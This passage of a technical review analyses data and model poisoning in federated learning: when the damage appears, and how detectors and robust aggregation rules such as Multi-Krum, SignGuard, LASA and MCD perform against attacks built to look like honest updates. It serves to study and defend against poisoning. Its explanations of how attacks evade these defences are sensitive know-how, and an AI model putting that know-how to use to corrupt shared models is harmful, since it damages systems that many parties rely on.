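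Wei and colleagues give one reason why late rounds might be more vulnerable. On Fashion-MNIST, honest updates shrank as the model converged, while poisoned ones stayed about as long as before. A poisoned update therefore has more influence on the average late in training, but it is also easier to spot by its length.

They add that poisoning usually needs several rounds to take effect and that the damage can last for 30 to 50 rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues saw a much faster recovery, perhaps because an occasional bad round moves the model less than a long series of rounds dominated by malicious clients.

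Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared different attacks on a ten-round schedule. A quarter of the clients were malicious, and the task was to recognise handwritten digits. The malicious clients attacked in all ten rounds, in three rounds in the middle or in the last three. Final accuracy, in percent, was:

| Attack and model | No attack | All rounds | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
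|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, logistic regression | 86.8 | 61.9 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| Flipped labels, convolutional network | 94.5 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 75.6 |
| Altered updates, convolutional network | 94.5 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Generated images with wrong labels, convolutional network | 94.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Generated images with wrong labels, random forest | 77.7 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 61.1 |

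The convolutional network, a standard image classifier, recovered from flipped labels within the few clean rounds that followed the middle attack. It did not recover from altered updates, which left it close to random guessing. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy may fail to recover from severe model poisoning even after several clean rounds. So how well honest clients can repair a model depends on how badly the attack damaged it, and ten rounds may be too few to show a slow recovery.

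The random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The server adds each round's trees to the collection instead of averaging them, so poisoned trees stay in the model permanently. This probably explains why clean rounds after the middle attack didn't restore the forest's accuracy.

The generated images are the closest of these attacks to realistic poison, although their labels are wrong. They lowered the convolutional network's score by about 3 to 4 points no matter when they arrived. Ten poisoned rounds did no more harm than three. This is only weak evidence that the damage didn't build up, because the runs were short, the task was easy and the tables don't show how much results varied between runs. Flipped labels did more harm to the same network in three rounds than in ten, which suggests that chance may have played a large part.

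### Lasting harm from the first rounds

A critical learning period is an early phase of training in which a temporary fault in the data permanently lowers the model's performance. The term comes from biology. For example, a child whose cataract is removed too late may never see well with that eye.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 photos by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred photos for a while, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. They also tried blurring the photos for 40 passes, starting at different points in training. This did the most harm when it began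 around pass 30 and had little or no effect late in training.

This is the reverse of the pattern for flipped labels, and late measurement can't explain it, because every network in the main experiment had the same 160 clean passes to recover. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down or shuffled the class labels instead, the network recovered soon after they corrected the fault. A network can adapt to shuffled labels by changing its last layer, while its earlier layers still learn useful features. With blurred images, the earlier layers learn to represent images as if fine detail didn't exist. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, presumably because the network learns nothing about images from noise, so it has no false features to unlearn.

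*Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and Li, 2021) found critical periods in a system with 64 clients, 12 of which trained in each round. Every client started with only part of its data, 30% in one set of runs. If the clients didn't switch to their full data by about round 20, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, however long training continued.

This effect also appeared when Yan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it by 3% per round. That decline could have caused the effect, because by round 100 the learning rate was below 5% of its starting value and the model could hardly change. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods even in networks whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix, so these periods don't seem to depend on the details of one type of network.

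The results on flipped labels fit this research fairly well. Flipped labels resemble the shuffled labels that Achille and colleagues found harmless in the long run, so we would expect a model to recover from early poisoning. The faults in the critical-period experiments also affected all of the training data, whereas honest clients in a poisoned federation supply good examples from the first round, so the model never has to learn from bad data alone. Yan and colleagues withheld data rather than corrupting it.

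Realistic poison could behave differently from flipped labels. The images from VagueGAN and PCDM keep their correct labels but lose fine detail, which makes them more like the blurred photos. Early exposure might therefore do lasting harm, or it might do very little because most clients would still be training on sharp images. Researchers could test this by stopping PCDM at round 75 and training on clean data until round 200, as Tolpegin and colleagues did with flipped labels.

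One study of model poisoning does suggest that early attacks do more damage. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Critical Learning Periods*, used more malicious clients during the critical period and fewer afterwards. In the most extreme of many combinations of attack, dataset and aggregation rule, accuracy fell 6.85 times as much as it did under the same attack at constant strength. But the attacks continued at a lower level after the critical period, so the result doesn't show that early damage survives clean training.

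### Poison that waits

A data poisoner can wait by training on its genuine data and switching to poisoned data later. Its early updates are then honest, but the poison has less time to work. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) describes a test of starting points between rounds 1 and 450 on CIFAR-10, with a model that converged after about 200 rounds. Starting at round 100 already gave a high success rate, while very late starts did worse. The paper suggests that late starts left the model too few poisoned rounds to learn the backdoor. The starting point also determined which version of the global model the attacker used to design its trigger, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

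Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied a more elaborate form of waiting. Their attacker first makes the model sensitive to a particular later update while keeping its accuracy close to normal. An accuracy test doesn't reveal this, because it measures how the model performs now and not how it will respond to the next training step. For a small step on a batch of examples,

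change in test error ≈ −η × (test gradient · batch gradient)

where η is the learning rate and the dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. In normal training the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the product is positive and the error falls. The preparatory phase changes the model until the product is strongly negative for the chosen batch. A single step on that batch can then do great damage, even if its examples are perfectly ordinary.

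The best-known figures come from a simulation of federated learning by Pang and colleagues. They trained a model on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 passes. After 1,000 preparatory steps, its accuracy was 82.09%, and one update on a clean batch cut that to 27.66%. Without the preparation, a poisoned update lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

The sudden collapse depends on a gradual build-up that isn't visible in the accuracy figures. In a further test, a clean batch did no harm after 50 preparatory steps, leaving accuracy at 84.1%. The same kind of batch reduced accuracy to 63.0% after 200 steps and to 41.7% after 500. Limiting the length of the combined gradient helped if the limit was strict enough. The fall to 27.66% happened under a limit of 10, whereas accuracy after the final update was 69.5% under a limit of 1 and 81.0% under 0.1. Strict limits also slow normal training.

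This is model poisoning, so we can learn little from the figures about clients that can change only their data. The attacker altered gradients directly, knew the model's state and the random seeds, and could adjust its gradient to cancel those of honest clients. The simulation also treated each image in a batch of 100 as a separate client.

Pang and colleagues' tests of online learning, where one model trains on a stream of incoming data, are closer to realistic poison. Here the attacker could change only the images, by amounts that a person would hardly notice. The table shows accuracy before and after the final batch in the strongest version that left the training program alone, along with the effect of a poisoned batch without preparation:

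| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of the brightness range | With preparation | Without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 81.3% to 76.1% | 83.4% to 82.1% |
| 6% | 80.0% to 71.1% | 83.4% to 80.9% |
| 10% | 81.2% to 70.1% | 83.4% to 80.5% |

Preparation makes the final drop about four times as large in each case, but still far smaller than in the federated simulation. During preparation, accuracy was 2 to 3 points below its starting level. Kaur and colleagues saw ordinary variation of that size between rounds in their video model, so a server might not detect the decline.

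Even these tests favour the attacker, which designed new images for every batch using the current model, controlled the whole batch, and had no honest clients to dilute its effect. A client that reuses a fixed set of poisoned images can't carry out this attack. A client that remakes its images every round might manage part of it, but averaging with honest updates would weaken both the preparation and the final step. Pang and colleagues also define success as the drop after one step, which doesn't measure how quickly clean training would repair the model.

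### Three reasons for late damage

Damage can appear late because the attack effect builds up slowly, because the attacker waits, or because nobody measures the damage when it begins. These possibilities look different if one compares the poisoned model with a clean copy after every round:

| Reason | Parameters | Accuracy compared with the clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow build-up | Drift further away with continued poisoning | Little difference at first, then a growing gap |
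| Deliberate wait | No attack effect before the start, or a hidden preparatory change | Little difference until the attacker acts |
| Late measurement | Already different | Already lower on the affected inputs |

In the VagueGAN attack, each malicious client makes its poisoned images before federated training begins and uses them from the first round. Such clients could wait, but the experiments with VagueGAN and PCDM don't test this, so a deliberate wait doesn't explain the published results on realistic poison that lowers overall accuracy.

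A slow build-up is plausible in theory, but the main results for these attacks can't confirm it. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) defines the harm from VagueGAN as the loss of accuracy in each round, but its results table gives only one accuracy for each 200-round run. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photos in 100 classes, accuracy was 49.3% without an attack and 29.4% with 30% of clients malicious. This 20-point gap could have opened in round 10 or round 150. Sun and colleagues also report single accuracies in their main comparison of PCDM with older attacks.

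The best round-by-round evidence comes from related attacks. The heat maps in *Accuracy is Not Enough* support a gradual change inside the model, but accuracy didn't fall later. The backdoor in *Federated Art Chase* took tens of rounds to develop, but it used wrong labels. According to the same paper, coordinated relabelling of most of a class should change the model's answers within a few rounds, so a long delay isn't a general feature of poisoning.

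Late measurement is the best-supported explanation for damage appearing late, because it follows from what a server can observe. In the dog-to-cat attack, a malicious client in the last round lowered recall by 15.6 points, which would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.6 points. A server that never tests each class separately could easily miss this damage, even if it began in the first poisoned round. A server may also check for malicious clients only occasionally. MCD, the detector built to catch VagueGAN, runs once every few tens of rounds, so it can't raise an alarm before its next run even if the damage is immediate.

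The evidence that servers detect damage from realistic poisoned data late is therefore stronger than the evidence that the damage begins late. Researchers could test directly when the damage begins by training a clean and a poisoned model from the same starting weights, with the same clients selected in each round and the same batch orders, and measuring accuracy by class after every round.

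## Comparing clients with each other in a single round

A server can compare the clients' parameter vectors as they arrive and leave out the unusual ones before it averages, without waiting for accuracy to fall. Most of the methods below were built for model poisoning, and they work much better against it than against realistic poisoned data.

### Flipped labels on a PCA plot

Tolpegin and colleagues designed their PCA detector for flipped labels, and it uses only a small part of each vector:

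1. The server picks a class it suspects, such as dogs, and a range of past rounds.
2. For every client in those rounds, it subtracts the global model from the client's parameter vector and keeps only the weights that feed the "dog" output.
3. It puts all these shortened vectors in one list and standardises them, so that each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the list. This stops a few weights with large values from dominating the result.
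4. PCA reduces each vector to two numbers, which the server plots as a point.

A server with no particular class to check repeats this for every class. One run covers all the labels the attacker might have given to dogs.

Flipped labels stand out because of how training changes these weights. With the usual error measure, one step on one photo changes the weights behind the "dog" output by

η × (y − p) × φ

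Here φ is the list of numbers that the network computes from the photo just before its final decision, p is the probability the model gives to "dog", and y is 1 if the label is "dog" and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.7 for a dog photo, an honest client adds 0.3ηφ to the weights, while a client that has relabelled the photo as a cat subtracts 0.7ηφ. Since φ is similar for most dog photos, these changes add up across each client's data, in opposite directions for the two groups, which separates them on the plot.

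With realistic poison the label is correct, so y stays at 1. An unclear dog photo pushes the weights in the same general direction as a sharp one, so the detector loses its main signal. In Sun and colleagues' PCA plots of the attacks they compared, clients with flipped labels were separate from the honest clients, while PCDM's clients overlapped with the honest ones in both position and spread.

Tolpegin and colleagues' plots also pool 950 points, from five clients in each of 190 rounds. When one client in 50 was malicious, about 19 of the points came from it. A single round has only five points, and in nine rounds out of ten none would come from the malicious client. They suggest that a server could cluster the updates before averaging in each round, but their plots only show updates pooled across rounds. The method also treats the malicious client's points as unrelated, so it doesn't track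 individual clients.

The clusters stayed separate after pooling, even though the global model changes a lot over 190 rounds. One likely reason is that the published algorithm subtracts the new global model, which is the average of that round's vectors. This removes any movement that all the round's clients share.

### Distances between whole vectors

Multi-Krum measures the distance between complete vectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced the underlying rule, Krum, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They first proved that a single client that can send anything can force a weighted average to take any value. Two attackers can also defeat the simpler rule of choosing the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme vector, which pulls the average away from the honest clients, and the other sends a vector at exactly that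 average, which the rule then selects.

Krum avoids the problem by ignoring distant vectors. If there are n clients and at most f of them are malicious, client i gets

score(i) = sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors nearest to x_i

Krum keeps the vector with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, where m can be as large as n − f.

Take seven clients, two of them malicious, and a model with one parameter. Each score then uses the three nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum with m = 5 keeps five values:

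| Client | Value | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, rare data | −6 | 149 | No |
| Honest | 0 | 14 | No |
| Honest | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Honest | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Honest | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Malicious | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Malicious | 4 | 5 | Yes |

The honest clients' average is 0. Plain averaging gives 1.1, while Multi-Krum gives 2.8 because both clients it drops are honest. The two malicious clients sit at the edge of the honest group, close to each other, and so lower each other's scores enough that Multi-Krum keeps them. The numbers are contrived, but they show how Multi-Krum can give poison more influence than plain averaging does.

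Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum wouldn't cover most federated learning. It assumes that honest updates are random draws from one distribution, which requires IID data. It also requires the noise in honest updates to be small. With 20 clients, six of them malicious (about the numbers in a PCDM round with 30% malicious clients), the distance between a typical honest update and the true gradient must be at most about a fourteenth of the gradient's length. This is a demanding condition, though larger batches reduce the noise.

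Multi-Krum had no such proof at all until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure an aggregation rule by its worst case of

κ = (squared distance from the result to the honest average) / (spread of the honest vectors)

where the spread is the average squared distance of honest vectors from their own average. No rule can get κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.75 for six malicious clients out of 20. For Multi-Krum with m = 14, their formulas put κ between 3 and 7.8. The attackers can therefore move the result at least 1.7 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest vector lies, but not arbitrarily far, as they could with plain averaging. This is useful protection against extreme vectors. It means little for realistic poison, whose effect on an update may already be smaller than the honest spread.

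### Direction, projection and local density

According to Sun and colleagues, the server in CONTRA computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients' updates and flags clients whose updates deviate strongly in direction from the rest. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, so an attacker gains nothing by shrinking it. But honest clients with unusual data also send updates that point in unusual directions, like client C in the toy example at the start, whose similarity to client A was only 0.28.

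DnC, short for Divide and Conquer, looks along the direction in which the clients differ most. The server samples some of the parameters, finds the first principal direction v of the sampled updates, and computes

score(i) = (v · (x_i − average of all x))²

It then removes the clients with the highest scores. In the toy example, A, B and C score about 0.03, 0.07 and 0.19, so it would remove C first.

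This partly solves the problem of high dimensions, because DnC measures along the poison's direction if the poison is the largest source of difference between clients. On non-IID data, realistic poison probably isn't the largest source, and the server then removes honest clients with rare data instead.

LoMar replaces the single centre with local comparisons. *LoMar* (2022) describes two phases. The server first estimates how densely other updates surround each update, using only its k nearest neighbours as a reference, and then applies a threshold meant to keep clean updates from being rejected. With the common Gaussian kernel, such a density estimate is

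density(i) = average over the k neighbours of exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2h²)

where h sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution fades with distance. The advantage should be greatest when honest clients form several groups. A client in a small, scattered group can pass because its neighbours are just as isolated, even though the whole group is far from the overall average. A single hospital with unique data has no such neighbours, and a group of attackers with similar poison does.

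### Signs and lengths together

SignGuard checks both the length of each client's update and the signs of its entries. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* to counter a model poisoning attack called "A Little Is Enough". The attacker sets each entry of its update to the clients' mean minus a small multiple of their standard deviation. If an entry has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a multiple of 0.3 gives −0.2, which is an ordinary value with the wrong sign. The whole update can then be closer to the average than some honest ones, so it passes distance tests. But shifting many entries this way changes the share that are positive, which the sign test can detect.

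The server runs these steps in each round:

1. It finds the median length M of all updates and keeps those between 0.1 and 3 times M.
2. It takes a random 10% of the parameters and computes the shares of positive, negative and zero entries in each update.
3. It clusters the clients by these three shares and keeps the largest cluster.
4. It shortens any update longer than M and averages the clients that passed both tests.

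The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. The tests used 50 clients with IID data, ten of them malicious. They included flipped labels, which is data poisoning, and ByzMean, a strong form of model poisoning in which some attackers choose a harmful vector and the others send whatever makes the round's average equal to it. Accuracy was, in percent:

| Aggregation | Photos (CIFAR-10), no attack | Photos, flipped labels | Photos, ByzMean | News topics, no attack | News topics, flipped labels | News topics, ByzMean |
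|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2 | 92.0 | 17.2 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 25.1 |
| Median of each parameter | 74.2 | 71.2 | 23.5 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 29.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.1 | 92.3 | 50.4 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| DnC | 92.7 | 92.1 | 36.6 | 89.1 | 86.7 | 31.5 |
| SignGuard | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 89.2 |

SignGuard almost completely stopped ByzMean. Against flipped labels, it improved accuracy over plain averaging by 0.3 points on the photos and 0.1 on the news, where the attack had lowered accuracy by 2.6. Using the median lowered accuracy far more than the flipped labels did. These figures are based on the best accuracy reached during training, so they would not show damage that appears late.

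How often SignGuard rejects honest updates depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues counted these false alarms for five attacks. Under four of them, the server kept 95 to 97% of honest updates and no malicious ones. When attackers reversed the sign of every entry in their updates, it kept only 69% of the honest updates and 39% of the malicious ones. The network's updates had about as many positive as negative entries, so reversing them all hardly changed the share of each. There is no obvious reason why training on realistic images would change those shares either.

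LASA applies similar tests to each layer of the network separately, because layers differ in size and learn at different speeds. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, are a different group from the one behind SignGuard. Their server first sets the smallest 30% of entries in each update to zero. For each layer, it then computes the length of the client's update and its "positive direction purity":

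purity = ½ × (1 + (positive entries − negative entries) / (non-zero entries))

This is just the share of non-zero entries that are positive. A layer with 60 positive and 40 negative entries has a purity of 0.6. The server converts both measures into scores,

score = (client's value − median of all clients) / standard deviation

and averages the layer over the clients whose two scores are both within set limits. A client can therefore lose one layer and still contribute the rest.

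On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both limits were one standard deviation. If honest values follow a bell curve and the two measures are independent, only 47% of honest clients pass for a given layer. Yet Xu and colleagues report very few false alarms on Shakespeare's plays, where SignGuard wrongly rejected about 15% of honest updates per round. This may be partly because they used a looser limit on length there, and partly because they measured false alarms under ByzMean, whose extreme updates can inflate the standard deviation, making honest clients look close to the median. Realistic poison wouldn't inflate it much, so LASA may then discard many more honest layers.

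Uneven data are a problem for LASA too. Under the ByzMean attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 84.3% with mildly uneven data to 56.0% with very uneven data. SignGuard fell from 83.3% to 51.9% and Multi-Krum from 74.8% to 26.3%. Some of that loss would occur without an attack. All eight attacks in the LASA experiments were model poisoning, so the experiments didn't test how it handles poisoned data.

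### Learning what honest updates look like

The methods so far define "normal" from a single round and assume that most clients in that round are honest. Two newer methods use outside knowledge about honest updates.

GShield, published in December 2025, relies on a few early rounds in which it assumes there are no attackers. In each of these "safe" rounds the server takes the gradients of the network's last layer, computes their cosine similarities and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarity scores. After the safe rounds it fits a bell curve to these values, and from then on it rejects any client for which

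|similarity − μ| / σ

exceeds a threshold. Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested this with flipped labels and non-IID data, using 50 clients, half of them in each round. The table gives the recall for the attacked class, in percent, on a dataset of encrypted network traffic, after five safe rounds:

| Malicious clients | GShield | FLAME | Median of each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
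| 10% | 88.4 | 74.8 | 79.9 |
| 15% | 88.9 | 44.6 | 53.2 |
| 20% | 83.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

GShield's advantage is very large with 20% or more malicious clients, but the 43 to 65% gain reported in the paper's abstract comes from the row with 5%. The other methods did much worse in that row than they did with 10% malicious clients, so chance or some quirk of the set-up probably accounts for much of the gap. The gains were smaller on pictures of clothing, where recall with 25% malicious clients was 92.3% with GShield, 88.8% with trimmed mean and 80.5% with Krum.

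The main weakness is the assumption that the early rounds are safe. In the VagueGAN and PCDM attacks, malicious clients send poisoned updates from the first round, so the server would build its baseline for honest behavior partly from those updates. A baseline fixed after 5 to 15 rounds may also go out of date, since Han and colleagues found that honest clients' parameters move further apart as training continues. Splitting clients into two clusters also always produces a smaller one, even when every client is honest.

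*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) addresses that last problem. It assumes that the server knows a few clients to be honest. The server projects all updates onto the first two principal directions and clusters them by linking points within a certain radius of each other. It sets the radius from the distances between the known honest clients, so the radius adapts as training goes on. This method can return a single cluster when nobody attacks. The server keeps the cluster that contains or lies nearest to the known honest clients.

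Honest clients with rare data may still fall outside the cluster. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the cluster's edge, and the server clusters again. If these points now link an isolated client to the cluster, the server keeps that client. The server leaves the artificial points out of the average.

Because EnCAgg starts from known honest clients, it can work even when most clients are malicious. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and no attack, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, it reached 81.0% with 10% of clients malicious and 80.7% with 60%, while plain averaging fell to 37.1% and 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the method and hid its changes in directions the two-dimensional projection leaves out. With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy was 94.7% with EnCAgg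 and 73.1% with plain averaging, so this attack had limited success.

All of these were model poisoning attacks. The method works only if malicious updates differ from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other, and realistic poison is meant to prevent that. If PCDM's updates overlap with honest ones on a PCA plot, as Sun and colleagues found, EnCAgg would probably place them in the honest cluster. The generated points might even help connect PCDM's updates to that cluster.

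### PCDM against these defences

Sun and colleagues tested PCDM on Fashion-MNIST against eight detectors, including the PCA method, CONTRA, DnC and LoMar. They report that the detectors did well against flipped labels, moderately well against added noise and poorly against generated images. MCD, which observes clients over many rounds, did relatively well against noise and VagueGAN but also failed to detect PCDM.

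They summarise each detector with a composite score:

100 × (0.6 × detection rate + 0.4 × (1 − false alarm rate))

This score is easy to misread. A detector that flags no clients gets 40 points, and one that flags every client gets 60. Flagging every client is useless, but it scores higher than finding 30% of the malicious clients with no false alarms, which gets 58.

The second test measured accuracy under robust aggregation, using the ResNet-18 image classifier. The global model's accuracy after 200 rounds was, in percent:

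| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | SignGuard | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.25 | 83.51 | 89.90 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.79 | 83.40 | 87.69 | 89.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 87.61 | 83.11 | 87.30 | 88.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 84.73 | 82.79 | 85.32 | 85.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 65.99 | 52.66 | 63.64 | 63.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 63.59 | 52.38 | 61.73 | 63.23 |
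| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 60.73 | 51.69 | 60.89 | 62.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 55.26 | 50.68 | 56.83 | 61.15 |

On CIFAR-100, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 13 points even with no malicious clients. It lost only 2 more points as the malicious share rose to 30%, which makes it look robust. On both datasets, plain averaging with 30% of clients malicious was still more accurate than Multi-Krum with none.

That loss of accuracy may come from the implementation. In the LASA experiments, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-100 without an attack fell by almost the same amount, from 65.98% to 52.71%. They describe Multi-Krum as selecting a single client's model, but that is how Krum works. In the SignGuard experiments, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 points, compared with almost 7 in Sun and colleagues' table. The SignGuard team gave the algorithm the exact number of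 malicious clients and had clients take one training step per round, so the settings differ in other ways too. Still, the drop should depend heavily on how many vectors the server keeps, and 13 points may not be typical.

LASA did best against PCDM on CIFAR-100. When the share of malicious clients rose from zero to 30%, plain averaging lost 10.7 points, SignGuard lost 6.8, and LASA lost 2.8. LASA ended 4.8 points below plain averaging without an attack, so it prevented more than half of the damage. On CIFAR-10, however, LASA lost 6.1 points, slightly more than plain averaging, and finished only 1.1 points ahead of it.

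Sun and colleagues stress the accuracy losses, writing that PCDM "can effectively bypass current advanced robust defenses" and treating this as proof that its updates are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. But in their own table, LASA loses only 2.8 points on CIFAR-100, which supports emphasising how well that defence held up. A fall in accuracy also doesn't prove that poisoned updates got through. Xu and colleagues note about SignGuard that even the best defence leaves a small gap, because the model goes without the malicious clients' data, and some of LASA's loss may have the same cause. The shares of honest and malicious updates that each rule accepted would help to settle the question.

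Differences of a point or two mean little here. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, LASA was 1.7 points better than plain averaging in Sun and colleagues' experiments but 0.7 points worse in its developers' experiments.

With 10% of clients malicious, the defences helped little, if at all. On CIFAR-100, plain averaging reached 63.6% accuracy, slightly more than LASA and 1.9 points more than SignGuard. LASA did better than plain averaging only when 20% of clients were malicious. A group of ten hospitals with two or three dishonest members might therefore benefit from LASA, although nobody has tested PCDM in such a group. If Shejwalkar and colleagues are right that at most 0.1% of phones carry out data poisoning, the operator of a phone network would need another reason, such as model poisoning, to give up plain averaging.

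## Following each client over many rounds

A server that stores each client's results can average them over many rounds, which cancels much of the noise from the order of the training batches. The effect of poisoned data remains, because the client trains on the same poisoned images each time, but so does the effect of anything unusual about an honest client's data. The detectors below handle this problem in different ways, and so far none reliably catches poison as varied as PCDM's.

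### How much a longer record adds

Take the earlier test with one score per client, in which poison raises the average score by half a standard deviation. If the server averages n independent scores from the same client, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√n while the shift stays at 0.5. The shift is then 0.5 × √n standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this gives:

| Scores per client | Shift, in standard deviations | Detection rate | Average wait if the client trains in one round of five |
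|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13% | 5 rounds |
| 5 | 1.1 | 30% | 25 rounds |
| 10 | 1.6 | 47% | 50 rounds |
| 20 | 2.2 | 72% | 100 rounds |
| 40 | 3.2 | 94% | 200 rounds |

With 90 honest and 10 malicious clients, 20 scores per client would let the server catch about seven malicious clients, up from 1.3 with a single score, for the same 4.5 false alarms. But in the PCDM experiments, only 20 of 100 clients trained in each round, so the server would need 100 of the 200 rounds to collect 20 scores for a typical client.

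Real scores aren't independent from round to round. An honest client with rare data tends to score high in every round, and averaging doesn't remove that. Suppose a share v of the variance among honest scores comes from these lasting differences between clients, and the rest is new in each round. The variance of an average of n scores is then v + (1 − v)/n, which never falls below v. If v is 0.1, averaging 20 scores catches 37% of malicious clients, instead of the 72% it would catch if scores were independent, and averaging an unlimited number catches only 47%. If v is 0.5, the limit is 17%, barely better than using one round.

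A server can remove lasting differences between clients by comparing each client with its own past instead of with other clients. But this also hides steady poisoning, because a client that has trained on the same poisoned images since round 1 has no clean past to compare with.

### Centroids and footprints in MCD

*A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* describes MCD, the detector that the VagueGAN group built. MCD compares clients with each other, but only after summarising many rounds of each client's results:

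1. Over a period of 80 rounds, the server collects the parameter vectors of every client it still trusts and uses PCA to reduce each vector to a point in two dimensions.
2. For each client, it computes the centroid, which is the average position of the client's points, and the footprint, which is their average distance from the centroid.
3. It starts from one client that is certainly honest. The server can play this part itself by training a model on its own data. It adds the clients whose centroids and footprints are close enough to those of the trusted client, and averages the group to get a baseline centroid and a baseline footprint.
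4. It gives every client a score for how far it departs from the baseline.
5. It removes every client whose score exceeds a set multiple of the median score, somewhere between 1 and 3. After another 80 rounds, it repeats the process with the remaining clients.

With the weights used in the experiments, the score is

score = (distance from the client's centroid to the baseline centroid) / (baseline footprint) + 2 × |baseline footprint − client's footprint|

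Points from different rounds are comparable only if the server uses the same two PCA directions for all of them, so it has to keep the full vectors until it has chosen those directions. With five clients per round, it has to store 400 vectors per period, or about 8 GB for a model the size of McMahan and colleagues' next-word predictor.

The main worked example is a run on Fashion-MNIST with IID data. The system had 20 clients, four of them using VagueGAN, and the server drew five per round, so each client supplied about 20 points in 80 rounds. These are the four malicious clients and four of the sixteen honest ones:

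| Client | Centroid | Footprint | Printed score | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, malicious | (−2.52, 0.93) | 0.92 | 8.92 | 9.7 |
| 1, malicious | (−1.95, 1.07) | 1.01 | 8.64 | 9.5 |
| 16, malicious | (−1.58, 4.02) | 1.28 | 8.48 | 9.3 |
| 10, malicious | (−1.66, 1.02) | 1.35 | 7.90 | 8.7 |
| 5, honest | (0.01, −0.88) | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.7 |
| 8, honest | (−2.01, 0.32) | 4.54 | 1.35 | 2.4 |
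| 15, honest | (−0.56, 0.74) | 5.98 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 12, honest | (2.19, −0.11) | 8.33 | 0.43 | 6.0 |

The footprints completely separate the honest clients from the malicious ones. All sixteen honest clients have footprints between 3.29 and 8.33, and the largest malicious footprint is 1.35. The centroids don't help distinguish the two groups, since honest client 8's centroid is closer to malicious client 1's than malicious client 16's is.

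The scores are less reliable. The median printed score is about 1.57, so a threshold of twice the median flags the four malicious clients and honest client 5, while a threshold of 2.9 times the median flags only the malicious clients. But some printed scores don't match the printed formula. Client 12's footprint is far above the baseline of 5.55, so its score should be about 6.0, yet the table lists 0.43. The printed scores seem to penalise only small footprints. Applying the formula to all twenty clients gives a median of 3.1. A threshold of twice that median flags exactly the four malicious clients, while 2.9 times the median misses client 10.

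The baseline has a similar problem. The printed value of 5.55 is the average footprint of the sixteen honest clients alone, but the published rule for choosing the baseline group can't exclude a client for having a small footprint. It accepts any footprint that differs from the trusted client's by less than twice the trusted client's footprint, which includes every footprint less than three times the trusted client's, however small. All twenty clients qualify no matter which honest client is the trusted one, and the baseline becomes 4.67. The formula then gives the two honest clients with footprints above 8 about the same scores as the malicious ones. A simple lower limit on the footprint would have worked better in this run.

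Cruder attacks leave different traces. Four clients that flipped labels had footprints of normal size, but their centroids lay between 21 and 24 along the first PCA direction, while every honest centroid was below zero. Heavy noise moved the centroids and also enlarged the footprints to between 4.9 and 6.2, compared with about 0.7 to 1.1 for honest clients. Honest footprints were several times larger in the VagueGAN run than in the noise run, so a server can't use the same footprint limit for every training run.

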